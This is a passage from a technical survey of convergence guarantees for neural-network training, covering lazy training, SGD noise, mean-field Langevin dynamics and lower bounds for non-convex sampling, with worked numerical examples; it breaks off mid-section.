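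The argument fails when there are fewer weights (d) than training examples (n). The matrix J has one column per weight, so the rank of K is at most d. If d < n, the smallest eigenvalue of K is therefore zero, and so is the lower bound on the gradient. Language models often have d < n. For example, Meta trained its 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, each of which serves as a training example. The loss can still fall quickly when the errors lie mostly in directions where K is large, but proving this would require assumptions about the targets that these theorems do not make.

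### Adding the noise of random batches

Chatterjee's theorem covers only gradient descent with exact gradients. Lugosi and Nualart (2024), in *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent*, extend it to a continuous-time model of SGD:

dW(t) = −∇F(W(t)) dt + √η Σ(W(t))^½ dB(t).

Here Σ(w) is the covariance matrix of the gradient on one random example. Unlike the noise in the Langevin diffusion, this noise depends on the weights. Lugosi and Nualart assume that some weights fit every example exactly. At such weights every example's gradient is zero, so the noise vanishes and a run that reaches zero loss stays there, whereas the Langevin diffusion keeps moving.

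Noise raises the loss on average where the loss curves upwards, by an amount proportional to η, the noise covariance and the curvature. Let G be the largest value in the ball of this increase divided by ηF. The loss then shrinks at an average rate of at least

θ = α − ηG,

which is positive when the step size is small enough. Noise can also carry the weights out of the ball, so the theorem holds only with some probability. The chance of staying inside and converging is at least 1 − p, where p is 2√F(w₀)/(r√θ) multiplied by a factor that tends to 1 as η shrinks. Without noise, p < 1 is exactly Chatterjee's condition, and Lugosi and Nualart restate it with the same constant 4.

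We can try this on the two-weight network by letting the inputs vary. Suppose each example's target equals its input x, and x² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average loss is still ½(ab − 1)². For the start (3, 0) with radius 1 and η = 0.01, α is 8, G is about 64 and the guaranteed chance of success is only 25%. As η tends to zero, the guarantee rises only to 50%, although success is certain without noise. Lugosi and Nualart suspect that this gap is an artefact of the proof. This example supports them, because each SGD step is the exact gradient step multiplied by 0.5 or 1.5, so SGD always converges at this step size.

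They apply their result to linear networks of any depth. The targets must be an exact linear function of bounded inputs that vary in every direction. The starting weights are similar to Chatterjee's, with a zero first layer, positive weights elsewhere and a large output layer. Training then succeeds with probability as close to 1 as desired if the output weights are large enough and η is small enough. Since the loss in this theorem is the average over the whole data distribution, convergence also means zero error on new data. A later version covers nonlinear networks with increasing activation functions, again with a special start and targets that the network can fit exactly.

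Lugosi and Nualart also speculate that in many problems the process converges from any start, because noise keeps moving the weights until they enter a good ball. They argue this is plausible because the noise stays substantial wherever the loss is not small. The two-weight network is an exception. On the line a = −b, the batch noise pushes the weights only along it, and a run that starts there ends at the saddle.

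Noah Oberweis and Semih Cayci apply a similar model to nonlinear networks in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*. Despite the title, the process is a continuous-time version of SGD with batch noise and no added Gaussian noise of constant size. They multiply the network's output by a factor s and initialize the network so that this output is zero. The scaling makes the output s times as sensitive to each weight, so the weights need to move only about 1/s as far to fit the data. In the width calculation above, this divides the required width by s².

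The proof has two parts. While the weights remain in a ball where the smallest eigenvalue of the unscaled kernel is at least λ, the expected gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as exp(−μλt). The constant μ measures how strongly the loss curves as a function of the outputs, and equals 1/n for the squared loss F. Without noise, the rate would be 2μλ. An assumption on the curvature, which holds when the step size is small enough, ensures that noise reduces this rate by at most half.

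The second part concerns the exit time, the moment when the weights first leave the ball. Oberweis and Cayci bound the expected distance from the start, which is proportional to 1/s because both the gradient term and the noise term carry that factor. Markov's inequality then shows that the probability of ever leaving is at most a constant divided by s. Combining the two parts, they state that the expected gap at time t is at most

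exp(−μλt) + O(s^(−1/q)) for any q > 1,

up to the size of the initial loss. The second term accounts for runs that leave the ball, and its proof has a weak point. It reuses the estimate of the loss from inside the ball for runs that have already left, where the assumptions no longer apply. The result for runs that stay inside does not depend on this step.

The theorem covers two-layer and deep networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, but it gives no required width in terms of n. It assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel at initialization is positive, which other papers show is likely when the network is wide enough.

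In their main experiment, Oberweis and Cayci trained a tanh network with 600 hidden units on 800 examples with 16 inputs each. A single tanh unit plus random noise generated the targets. They used s = 1/8, 8, 32 and 256. For the larger values, the weights stayed closer to their initial values and the smallest eigenvalue levelled off above zero, while at s = 1/8 it kept slowly declining. This matches the theory, but the guaranteed rate is slow. Their reference curve, computed from the initial kernel, is about exp(−0.000126t) and takes about 1.8 million steps of size 0.01 to fall tenfold.

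### Whether lazy networks learn features

Lazy training makes these proofs possible, but it is also the main objection to them. In the limit of infinite width, the network behaves as a linear model with a fixed kernel. As Tsipory and colleagues explain, the weights of such a network hardly move, so it learns no new features (internal representations suited to the task). This limits what it can express and may make it worse on new data. Networks in practice do learn features, so these proofs may not explain why practical training succeeds.

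When the two-weight network starts from (3, 0), training raises the hidden unit's output on the training example from 3 to 3.02 and the kernel from 9 to 9.2. From (0.1, 0.1), training raises the hidden output tenfold and the kernel a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2. Both runs reach zero loss, but Chatterjee's condition guarantees this only for the first, which barely changes the hidden unit. A start of the form (c, 0) satisfies the condition for some radius only when c is above 2, and the kernel then grows by less than 12%.

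One reply is that the theorems are meant only to explain why gradient descent can reach zero training loss on a non-convex loss. Chatterjee says that his result does not by itself imply any guarantee on new data. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it leaves open whether real training succeeds for the same reason.

Song and colleagues reply that a proof can keep the weights in a ball without making the network fully lazy. Their argument lets the smallest singular value of J fall by half and the largest grow by half, so the kernel may change considerably. They choose the scale of the initial weights to allow for this, and report experiments in which training may not be lazy. But their theorem does not show that the network learns useful features.

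Yang and Hu found that networks with standard scaling also become lazy at infinite width if the steps are small enough. Tsipory and colleagues suggest that real networks avoid this because their width is finite and practitioners use larger steps than the theory allows. If so, the small steps and large widths that make the proofs work also remove feature learning. One way to avoid this is to control the kernel without keeping the weights near their initial values, as Tsipory and colleagues did in October 2026.

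## Proofs for weights that move far from their start

Keeping the weights in a ball around their initial values makes convergence provable, but it leaves the hidden units almost unchanged. Several groups have found proofs that don't need this restriction. One line of work treats the hidden layer as a probability distribution over neurons and tracks that distribution during training. Tsipory and colleagues use injected noise to control the kernel of a deep network. Two papers from 2026 analyze SGD without added noise, on data simple enough for a direct calculation.

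### Training as the movement of a distribution

Take a two-layer network whose output is the average of its neurons' outputs:

f(x) = (1/width) · Σ_j h(x, θ_j),

where θ_j contains the weights of neuron j. The lazy two-layer network of the previous section divided the sum by √width. There, each neuron had to move only about 1/√width to change the output by 1. With an average, each neuron has to move a distance of order 1, however wide the network is.

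The network's output depends only on how its neurons are distributed, because their order doesn't matter. In the mean-field limit of infinite width, the hidden layer becomes a probability distribution q, and the output is the average of h under q. The output is linear in q, and the squared and logistic losses are convex in the output, so the training loss is convex in q, although it is not convex in the weights.

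In the two-weight network, a neuron with weights (a, b) outputs ab, so the neurons (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both output the target value, 1. Averaging their weights gives (0, 0), the saddle with a loss of ½, but a hidden layer with half of its neurons at each of these weight settings has an average output of 1 and a loss of zero.

Convexity alone doesn't guarantee success, because gradient steps move neurons gradually and cannot transfer them directly from one place to another. Noise helps by spreading the neurons everywhere. Suppose we train the network with LMC. Each neuron's gradient contains a factor of 1/width, so theorists multiply the step size by the width to compensate. The noise on a single neuron then corresponds to an inverse temperature of

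β₁ = β/width.

With many neurons and small steps, training approaches mean-field Langevin dynamics. Each neuron follows a Langevin diffusion, but the function it descends depends on the weights of all the other neurons.

Let G(q) be the training loss plus weight decay, (λ/2) times the average of ‖θ‖² under q. The dynamics minimise

J(q) = G(q) + (1/β₁) ∫ q log q.

The integral is the negative entropy of q, which is large when the neurons crowd together, so it represents the spreading effect of the noise. Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, independently proved that J falls exponentially to its minimum:

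J(q_t) − J(q*) ≤ exp(−2t/(β₁C_LS)) · (J(q_0) − J(q*)).

Earlier proofs of a rate needed strong noise or strong regularisation.

The proof compares q with a companion distribution. Let V_q(θ) be the rate at which G changes when we add a little probability at θ. For a network, it is

V_q(θ) = average over examples of (slope of the loss at the current output) · h(x, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The companion p_q is proportional to exp(−β₁V_q). It is the Gibbs distribution that the neurons would settle into if V_q stopped changing. Convexity of G implies

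KL(q, q*) ≤ β₁(J(q) − J(q*)) ≤ KL(q, p_q).

Along the dynamics, J falls at a rate of 1/β₁² times the average of ‖∇log(q/p_q)‖². A log-Sobolev inequality for p_q makes that average at least 2/C_LS times KL(q, p_q), and the right-hand inequality above turns this into a bound in terms of the gap in J. Unlike in an ordinary Langevin diffusion, p_q changes as the neurons move, so a single constant C_LS has to hold for every p_q along the way.

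### How the constant grows as the noise shrinks

Chizat gives C_LS explicitly for neurons whose output never exceeds some R in size. Weight decay on its own would make p_q a Gaussian with a log-Sobolev constant of 1/(λβ₁). With the logistic loss, whose slope is at most 1, the data term in V_q varies by at most 2R. The Holley–Stroock result on bounded changes to a loss then gives

C_LS ≤ e^(2Rβ₁)/(λβ₁).

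For the squared loss with targets of size at most B_y, the exponent is 2R(R + B_y)β₁.

The gap in J therefore shrinks at a rate of at least 2λe^(−2Rβ₁), which is tiny when β₁ is large. But a small β₁ makes the weight-decay penalty large. If a neuron gets no gradient from the data, the distribution of each of its weights converges to a Gaussian with variance 1/(λβ₁), so a neuron with d weights has an average weight-decay penalty of d/(2β₁). The table uses R = 1, λ = 0.01 and d = 10.

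| β₁ | Penalty caused by the noise | Time that guarantees a tenfold drop in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 850 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 50 | 0.1 | 3 × 10⁴⁵ |

The penalty is only a rough measure of the harm, because the noise partly averages out across neurons and so may affect the training loss less than the penalty suggests.

These numbers are poor, but far better than the general bounds for SGLD. A network with 1,000 such neurons has d = 10,000 weights, and β₁ = 50 corresponds to β = 50,000. The 2017 estimate of C_P is exponential in β + d, which is 60,000 here before multiplying by its constants. The mean-field exponent is 100, and it stays at 100 if we add neurons at the same β₁.

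Nitanda and colleagues also found a way to monitor convergence. On a training set, KL(q, p_q)/β₁ equals the gap between J and the value of a dual problem. The dual value never exceeds the minimum of J, so the gap bounds the remaining error even when the minimum is unknown. They tried this on a tanh network with 1,000 neurons, 1,000 examples and five inputs, and J and the dual value came close together towards the end of training.

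Chizat lists several limitations. The proof depends on noise, but networks of this kind often train well without it. The entropy term may hurt performance on new data. The usual neuron, with a trained output weight, has unbounded output, and ReLU neurons are also not smooth.

Some unbounded neurons satisfy the inequality if weight decay is strong enough. For the two-weight network with a logistic loss, Chizat's condition requires λ > 1. Without noise, however, the best network outputs zero once λ reaches ½, so the condition excludes every case in which the noiseless network would learn anything. Requiring strong weight decay had a similar effect for the squared loss.

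Chizat also proves that if the noise level 1/β₁ shrinks during training like a large enough constant divided by log t, then G approaches its true minimum at a rate of log log t/log t. Between t = 10⁶ and t = 10¹², that expression falls only from 0.19 to 0.12. Convergence can fail under a faster schedule, even for an ordinary Langevin diffusion. But in a small experiment with 50 particles, Chizat reduced the noise much faster, as 1/t, and consistently beat noiseless gradient descent, which stopped in poorer local minima. The task was to match a set of points and did not involve a neural network.

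### Finite widths and finite steps

Nitanda and colleagues also analysed the process with steps of size η. The contraction factor becomes exp(−ηk/(β₁C_LS)) after k steps, and an error proportional to ηβ₁C_LS remains. Reaching an error of ε takes a number of steps of order

(β₁C_LS)²/ε · log(1/ε).

With β₁ = 10, ε = 0.1 and the other values above, this is more than 10²² steps, ignoring constants and the logarithm. Squaring C_LS doubles the exponent to 4Rβ₁.

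This bound still assumes infinitely many neurons. In a finite network, random differences between the neurons and the infinite-width distribution feed back into the gradients, and older bounds on the resulting error grew exponentially with time. If the error is e^t/√width, a million neurons keep it below 1 only until t is about 7, while the most favourable row of the table requires t = 850. Extending the bound to finite networks requires that neurons that start out independent remain nearly independent, a property probabilists call propagation of chaos.

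*Convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda, 2023) gives an error bound that no longer grows with training time. The bound covers the errors from finite width, finite step size and mini-batch gradients together, for both ordinary SGD gradients and a variance-reduced version. This makes the mean-field theory a finite-time guarantee for an algorithm that people can run, although the guarantee still depends on the uniform log-Sobolev constant.

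*Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) uses a bound on the finite-width error to justify training several networks in parallel and then pooling their neurons into one wider network. Because each network's output is an average over its neurons, pooling networks of equal width is the same as averaging their outputs, and it brings the result closer to the infinite-width limit.

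Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, weakened the condition on the noise by showing that a Poincaré inequality is enough close to the limiting distribution. They note that C_LS is typically about β₁ times C_P when β₁ is large. At β₁ = 50 the gain is therefore a factor of about 50, which is small next to the e^100 in the table. Their result also does not cover how the neurons first get close to the limit.

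Other work omits the added noise and studies only how closely a finite network tracks the infinite one. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) pairs each neuron with an imaginary partner that starts at the same weights but moves as it would in an infinitely wide network trained on unlimited data. According to Tsipory and colleagues, the distance between the two grows only polynomially with time, under stability and local strong convexity assumptions that networks need not satisfy. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, obtained a bound that doesn't grow with time and shrinks polynomially in the smallest of the width, the number of examples and 1/η. But it assumes that the infinite network's loss converges, so it can only extend an existing convergence guarantee to finite width.

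### What the neurons learn

The main attraction of the mean-field theory is that neurons can learn features. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) studies which features the neurons learn and how much those features help on new data. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target depends on them only through a few hidden directions. The neurons' weights stay in a bounded region.

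At low temperature, the limiting distribution of the neurons forms a cluster near each hidden direction. It does so even though the entropy term penalises clustering. The effect appears sharply when 1/β₁ is around 1. With these features, the squared error on new data is about

(number of hidden directions) × (input dimension)/n,

up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate. With five directions, 1,000 inputs and 100,000 examples, the expression is 0.05. The theorem requires an activation function suited to how the target depends on the hidden directions. It also concerns the distribution that training approaches in the long run, so a guarantee after a stated time needs a separate bound on the speed of convergence.

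All of these results concern networks with one hidden layer. Mean-field theory mostly covers two or three layers of weights, and Tsipory and colleagues note that the dynamics may freeze in deeper networks.

### The second-law bound for deep networks

The theorem of Tsipory and colleagues applies to networks with any fixed number of hidden layers of equal width, under the standard scaling used in practice. The weights start as Gaussians with a variance of about one over the width and follow the Langevin diffusion. The weight decay matches the starting distribution, as in the generalisation bound of Harel and colleagues, so without data, noise and weight decay would balance and the distribution of the weights would never change.

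The individual weights would change, though. With no data, a weight in a layer after the first follows

dw = −(width/β) w dt + √(2/β) dB,

and its correlation with its starting value is exp(−width · t/β). After several multiples of the time β/width, the weights have almost nothing to do with the initial ones, and their distance from the start is about √2 times the length of the initial weight vector. The small ball of the lazy proofs cannot contain such a path. Yet the neural tangent kernel is as well conditioned as it was at the start, because the weights are effectively a new draw from the same distribution.

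The data distort this distribution, and the second-law inequality limits how much. For any non-negative function φ of the weights, any α > 1 and any time t,

E_t[φ] ≤ (E_0[e^(2(α−1)βF)])^(1/(2α)) · (E_0[φ^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α),

where F is the training loss without weight decay, E_t is the average at time t and E_0 the average at the start. Only the starting distribution appears on the right.

Let φ be 1 when the kernel is badly conditioned and 0 otherwise, and set α = 1 + 1/β. If the kernel is badly conditioned with probability p at the start, the probability that it is badly conditioned at any later time is at most a moderate constant times p^(1/(β+1)). For β = 500,000, p must be about 10^(−1,500,000) to keep this bound near one in a thousand.

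A very wide network can make p that small. Tsipory and colleagues prove that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel at the start is at least proportional to the width, except with a probability of about exp(−c · width/(n log n)), where c is a constant. Raising this probability to the power 1/β gives exp(−c · width/(βn log n)), which is small only if the width is larger than βn, up to logarithms. More noise means a smaller β, so noise makes the kernel easier to control, but in an earlier infinite-width analysis by Chen, Cao and colleagues, more noise weakened the control.

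The rest of the proof tracks the expected loss. By Itô's formula, the chain rule for diffusions, it changes at the rate

E[−‖∇F‖² + (1/β)ΔF − (1/β)⟨∇F, Λw⟩],

where ΔF is the sum of the second derivatives and Λ contains the inverse variances of the starting weights. The first term lowers the loss in proportion to the smallest kernel eigenvalue, as in the lazy proofs. The second and third terms come from the noise and the weight decay, and the second-law inequality bounds them too. The result is

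E[F at time t] ≤ (E[F at the start] − floor) · exp(−c′ · width · t/n) + floor.

The constant c′ depends on how well separated the training inputs are. The rate does not depend on β, because the proof avoids the log-Sobolev inequality, whose constant typically grows exponentially with β.

The noise still affects the floor. Up to constants, it is

β · exp(−c · width/(βn log n)) + n/β

for one hidden layer. For deeper networks, the last term becomes n²/β. A low floor therefore requires a large β, which in turn requires a large width. The following table leaves out constants and logarithms and uses n = 50,000 and a floor of 0.1.

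| Network | Required β | Required width | β here | Width here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | n/floor | n²/floor | 500,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Deeper | n²/floor | n³/floor | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |

These widths are larger than the best ones from lazy training. Tsipory and colleagues think a better proof could reduce the width for deep networks, but they consider the gap for one hidden layer intrinsic to their method. They also argue that no bound this general can hold with β much smaller than n.

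With 3,072 inputs, the one-hidden-layer network in the table has about 8 × 10¹³ weights, so the required β is still far smaller than d. The general bound on the Gibbs bias is useless in that regime.

For one hidden layer, switching off the noise once the loss is low also removes the floor. The noisy diffusion takes time of order n/width, up to logarithms, to reach a low loss. After the noise is switched off, the loss goes to zero with probability approaching 1 as n grows, provided that β is of order n and the width is of order n², both up to logarithms, and the input dimension is much smaller than √n. The proof applies the ball argument of Song and colleagues from the moment the noise stops, so the weights need not be near their initial values.

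The data conditions are mild. The inputs need equal norms and some separation, and the targets need only be bounded, so they can even be random. The other assumptions are more restrictive:

- Training runs in continuous time, so the theorem gives a duration and does not give a number of steps.
- The noise has the same strength in every direction and at all weights, unlike the batch noise of SGD.
- The loss is the squared loss, and the network has a single output and no biases.
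- The activation functions are smooth, and the one in the last hidden layer is bounded. Earlier layers may use GELU or Swish, which are smooth relatives of ReLU, but the theorem excludes ReLU itself.

The convergence proof does not settle whether these networks learn features. The loss falls on a time scale of n/width, and the noise replaces the weights on the longer scale β/width, so much of the fitting may happen while the weights still resemble the initial ones. Tsipory and colleagues say that their analysis does not rule out lazy behaviour, though in their experiments the output gradients did turn away from their initial directions. They could not extend the proof to the mean-field scaling, which would require β to be at least n times the width, while the kernel argument requires the width to be at least n times β. They think this conflict probably arises because their method preserves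 good properties of the initialization, whereas mean-field training is supposed to create new features that depend on the targets.

### SGD with any step size

The cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, allows a different kind of proof. In the two-weight network with squared loss, a large step can overshoot and make the next gradient even larger. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the outputs is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, so its size is bounded. The gradient noise and the curvature also shrink as the loss gets small.

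*Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-Entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) uses these facts to prove convergence for every step size. The network has one hidden layer with mean-field scaling and outer weights fixed at 1 or −1, and its inputs have norm at most 1. The training set must be linearly separable with margin γ, meaning that some linear classifier with weights of norm 1 scores the correct class of every example at least γ above every other class.

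The activation function must be smooth, with a slope between α and 1 everywhere, where α > 1/(1 + γ). For γ = 0.1, the slope must stay above about 0.91. Tanh and ReLU fail because their slopes approach or reach zero. The function 0.95z + 0.05 tanh(z) qualifies, but it is almost a straight line. The condition guarantees that each example keeps pushing the weights towards the separating classifier, even though the slope differs from class to class. With only two classes, any positive lower bound on the slope is enough.

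Set g = α(1 + γ) − 1, and let B be the batch size. The bound on the lowest expected loss over the first T steps is

[classes − 1 + 4 log²(g²ηT) + 16κ² + 2η²(1 + 1/B)² + g²‖w₀‖²/width]/(g²ηT),

where κ measures how far the activation function is from a straight line through the origin, and the actual step size is η times the width. Apart from the logarithm, the loss falls like 1/T.

This formula gives usable numbers. Suppose there are ten classes, γ = 0.1, the activation function is the one above, batches contain a single example, and training starts at zero, where the loss is 2.3. Reaching a bound of 0.1 then takes about 1.3 million steps at η = 1, about 570,000 at η = 10 and about 4 million at η = 100. Increasing η reduces the number of steps at first, but the η² term eventually outweighs the gain. The width doesn't affect the bound for a start at zero, and for a random start the last term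 stays bounded as the width grows.

However, the bound applies only to the step with the lowest loss, and the loss may jump up and down at other steps. Emmanouilidis and colleagues attribute some of these jumps to steps that are too large for the curvature, a regime known as the edge of stability. They also prove that the loss at the latest step falls like 1/t for as long as training stays inside a stable region of low loss. SGD enters this region with high probability and returns to it if the batch noise pushes it out. But with 50,000 examples and η = 1 in the example above, the region begins at a loss of about 10⁻⁹, and the first bound guarantees reaching that loss only after more than a quadrillion steps.

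The weights in this theorem can move any distance, and the loss approaches zero only as they grow without limit. The theorem doesn't show that the network learns anything a simpler model could not. Separability means a linear classifier already fits the training set perfectly, and the activation function is nearly linear. The separability assumption also rules out mislabelled examples that break the separation. In experiments outside the theorem, the loss of an eight-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 also fell roughly like 1/t, and faster with larger steps.

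### SGD that aligns first and fits later

In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) follow individual neurons from a small random start to a good fit. They train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network with SGD on one example at a time, with a constant step size and no weight decay. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is an exact linear function of the input, y = ⟨v, x⟩, where we can take v to have length 1.

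A ReLU network can represent this target with two neurons, one pointing along v and the other along −v, since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. With four or more neurons, there are infinitely many other exact fits. For example, two opposed pairs can point at equal angles on either side of v, so their sideways contributions cancel. Every exact fit is a stationary point for every batch, so the loss alone cannot explain why SGD would tend to reach one rather than another.

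The explanation lies in the early steps. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero and the target alone drives the updates. Averaged over Gaussian inputs, the target pulls the hidden weights of each neuron along v or −v, depending on the sign of its output weight, and the strength of the pull does not depend on where the neuron points. Let A be the size of the neuron's output weight and B the component of its hidden weights in the direction of the pull. The updates are approximately

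A → A + sB and B → B + sA,

for a small constant s proportional to η.

This is how the two-weight network leaves its saddle. The combination A + B grows exponentially, A − B decays, and the component perpendicular to v hardly changes. Each neuron therefore turns towards v or −v before the network produces noticeable output. Training that starts with B = −A would stay stuck, as the two-weight network does on the line a = −b, but the theorem excludes this case by requiring that no neuron initially points too far from its direction. Random starts meet this condition with high probability if the network is wide enough and has enough inputs.

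In the second phase, the aligned neurons grow until they fit the target. The hard part of the proof is showing that this growth doesn't disturb the alignment. Neurons pointing the same way stabilise one another overall, while those pointing in opposite directions respond to almost entirely different inputs and barely interact.

For a target accuracy ε, the theorem requires a start in which the product of each neuron's two weight sizes is of order ε⁴/√width. With high probability, the root-mean-square error on new data is then at most a constant times ε, and every neuron is within about ε log(1/ε) of its direction, measured in radians. Up to logarithms, this takes

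- (input dimension)/ε² training examples
- (input dimension)²/ε³ steps.

Since the width appears only inside logarithms, the theorem covers narrow networks that the lazy proofs cannot. With 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formulas give about a million examples and 370 million steps, ignoring unspecified constants. Ordinary least squares would recover the same function exactly from 100 examples. Tsikouras and colleagues acknowledge that least squares could solve the problem, but chose a simple target to isolate the question of which fit SGD selects.

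The theorem also predicts that, among neurons that point the same way, each one's share of the output is proportional to the square of its initial A + B. In 20 runs at each of three widths, from 4 to 64 neurons, the predicted and observed shares had a correlation of at least 0.948 on a logarithmic scale. In a larger run with 1,000 neurons and two inputs, all neurons first came within 0.05 radians of their directions after 3,540 steps, and the loss fell below one millionth after 6,440.

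The guarantee covers training only until the network first fits the target, and it does not establish whether the same run would later converge. Tsikouras and colleagues leave open the cases of larger starting weights and of targets more complicated than a linear function.

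## Lower bounds and counterexamples

Many of the guarantees so far have exponentially large constants or assume conditions that real networks do not meet. Better proofs may fix some of these problems. Lower bounds and counterexamples show which ones no proof can fix without further assumptions.

### The time needed to cross a ridge

With weight decay, the two-weight network has the loss ½(ab − 1)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²). If λ is below 1, this loss has two minima with equal loss, a = b = √(1 − λ) and a = b = −√(1 − λ), and a saddle at the origin. The loss at the saddle is ½(1 − λ)² higher than at the minima, or 0.405 higher for λ = 0.1.

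Bovier, Eckhoff, Gayrard and Klein (2004), in *Metastability in reversible diffusion processes*, proved a sharp formula for the average time that the Langevin diffusion takes to get from one minimum to another. For large β it is approximately

(2π/ω) · √(|det H_saddle| / det H_min) · exp(β × height),

where the height is measured from the starting minimum, H is the matrix of second derivatives and ω is the size of its negative eigenvalue at the saddle. For the two-weight network with λ = 0.1, the factor in front of the exponential is about 11.6.

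| β | Average wait | Steps at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 660 | 66,000 |
| 50 | 7.2 × 10⁹ | 7.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 × 10²⁰ |

The waiting time also determines the Poincaré constant. With two equally deep minima, C_P is about the average wait divided by 2β, which is 72 million at β = 50. This is roughly the true value, so no proof can give a much smaller one. A companion paper by Bovier, Gayrard and Klein (2005) gives sharp estimates of the spectral gap in general, and Raginsky and colleagues cite it to explain why C_P must grow exponentially with β when there are several minima.

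Changing the dynamics does not necessarily help. One can add a force that makes the process circulate without changing its Gibbs distribution, but *Non-reversible Metastable Diffusions with Gibbs Invariant Measure I* (2020) proves a formula of the same type for such diffusions. For random walks, *Metastability of non-reversible random walks in a potential field* (2016) finds that circulation mainly changes the factor ω, so the exponential remains.

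In this example, the long wait to cross between the minima does not harm training. The weights (a, b) and (−a, −b) give the same output for every input, so both minima are the same network. A run that starts near one of them settles there within a few tens of time units and does not need to cross. Larger networks have many such copies, since swapping two hidden units does not change the output. A bound on the distance to the Gibbs distribution has to include the time needed to visit all the copies, even though the training loss could be low long before then. Crossing matters for training only if the run starts in a poor minimum.

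### Limits for every sampling method

Another algorithm might avoid the ridge by jumping over it. Query lower bounds cover this case because they give a minimum number of times that any algorithm must evaluate the loss and its gradient, however it uses the results.

He and Zhang (2025), in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*, study Gibbs distributions of smooth losses. Let r² be an upper bound on the average squared norm of the weights under the Gibbs distribution, and suppose that the sampler's output may differ from it by at most ε in the probability of any event. In the worst case, the number of queries is at least

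(βMr²/(dε)) to a power proportional to d.

With 100 weights, ε = 0.01 and βMr²/d = 10, the explicit formula in the theorem gives about 10³⁵ queries.

In their proof, He and Zhang begin with a Gaussian distribution and add a wide ring on which the density is constant. They then raise the density in one small ball on the ring, giving it a probability of several times ε. The ring has room for exponentially many separate balls, and a query outside the raised ball gives no clue to its location. An algorithm that makes too few queries will probably miss the ball and sample from the wrong distribution.

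The same paper also gives an algorithm whose complexity has the same form as the lower bound, so the exponential dependence on d is tight up to the constant in the exponent. The algorithm divides the relevant region into small cubes, evaluates the loss in each, and uses the results to cut off regions of extremely low density. It then runs a Langevin method on the modified loss.

He and Zhang's hard losses are dissipative, though they do not discuss this, because each loss is exactly a quadratic bowl at distances above 2r/√ε from the origin and has a bounded gradient inside that radius. The 2017 theorem of Raginsky and colleagues therefore covers these losses, and no improvement of its proof could make the computation needed for sampling polynomial in d for every smooth and dissipative loss.

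Finding the minimum can be even harder than sampling. He and Zhang show that getting within 1/β of the lowest loss takes at least (αβMr²)^(d/2) queries in the worst case, where α is a fixed constant. When βMr² is proportional to d, the number of queries is exponential in d for sampling to a fixed accuracy, but grows like d^(d/2) for optimisation, which is 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 weights, ignoring constants. Optimisation is harder because it requires more precision. A Gibbs draw from a quadratic bowl in 100 weights has an average loss 50/β above the minimum, so a sampler can miss a deep but very narrow pit that an optimiser would have to find.

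### How large a non-convex region can be

The hard losses above can be non-convex over a wide area. Chak (2026), in *On theoretical guarantees and a blessing of dimensionality for nonconvex sampling*, asks how large the non-convex region can be before sampling becomes intractable. He assumes that the loss is smooth, has a stationary point at the origin, and curves upwards by at least m in every direction outside a ball of radius R. Sampling takes polynomially many queries if

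7R√(βM) · (1 + M/m)^(3/2) ≤ √(d − 1),

and it can take exponentially many if R√(βM) ≥ 208√(d · log(1 + M/m)). For a fixed β and fixed curvatures, the transition therefore happens when R is about √d.

The polynomial method flattens the loss inside the ball where it is non-convex, which makes the whole loss convex. A Langevin method then samples from the flattened distribution, and the algorithm weights each sample to correct for the flattening. This works because most of the volume in high dimensions is far from the centre, so if the ball is small enough, the Gibbs distribution puts little probability in it and the correction is mild.

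The polynomial case has limited use for training. Smoothness bounds the variation of the loss inside the ball by MR², which Chak's condition makes smaller than d/(392β). In a quadratic bowl, a Gibbs sample has average excess loss d/(2β), almost 200 times as large. The theorem therefore covers only bumps much smaller than the excess loss caused by the noise. Raising β reduces the excess loss and the limit on bump size by the same factor.

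Above the upper threshold, Chak hides a second mode of the distribution in one of exponentially many directions. His explicit lower bound is only about 53 evaluations for 100 weights, but 1.5 × 10³² for 1,000.

Chak also proves a lower bound for dissipative losses with b = 0, the strongest form of the condition. Such a loss has a single stationary point, at the origin, and the gradient step always pulls the weights towards it. In his example the loss is a steep quadratic bowl, except in a cone around a hidden direction, where the bowl is at least 16 times flatter. The flat part is so much larger in volume that it holds at least half of the probability. For 1,000 weights, a sampler may need about 41 billion evaluations to find the flat part, and this count grows exponentially with the number of weights.

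Plain gradient descent would minimise this loss easily. Sampling is hard only because the Gibbs distribution concentrates in a cone that an optimiser need not visit. Chak concludes that any Poincaré constant derived from smoothness and dissipativity alone must grow exponentially with d, even if b = 0. The 2017 estimate therefore depends exponentially on d partly because of its assumptions, and this dependence does not imply that training is slow.

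### The cost under a log-Sobolev inequality

Proofs that assume a log-Sobolev inequality avoid an explicit exponential, and one could hope that a better algorithm would also make them insensitive to the constant C_LS. Zhou and Suzuki (2026), in *Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities*, show that this is impossible. Define the condition number as

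κ = βM · C_LS.

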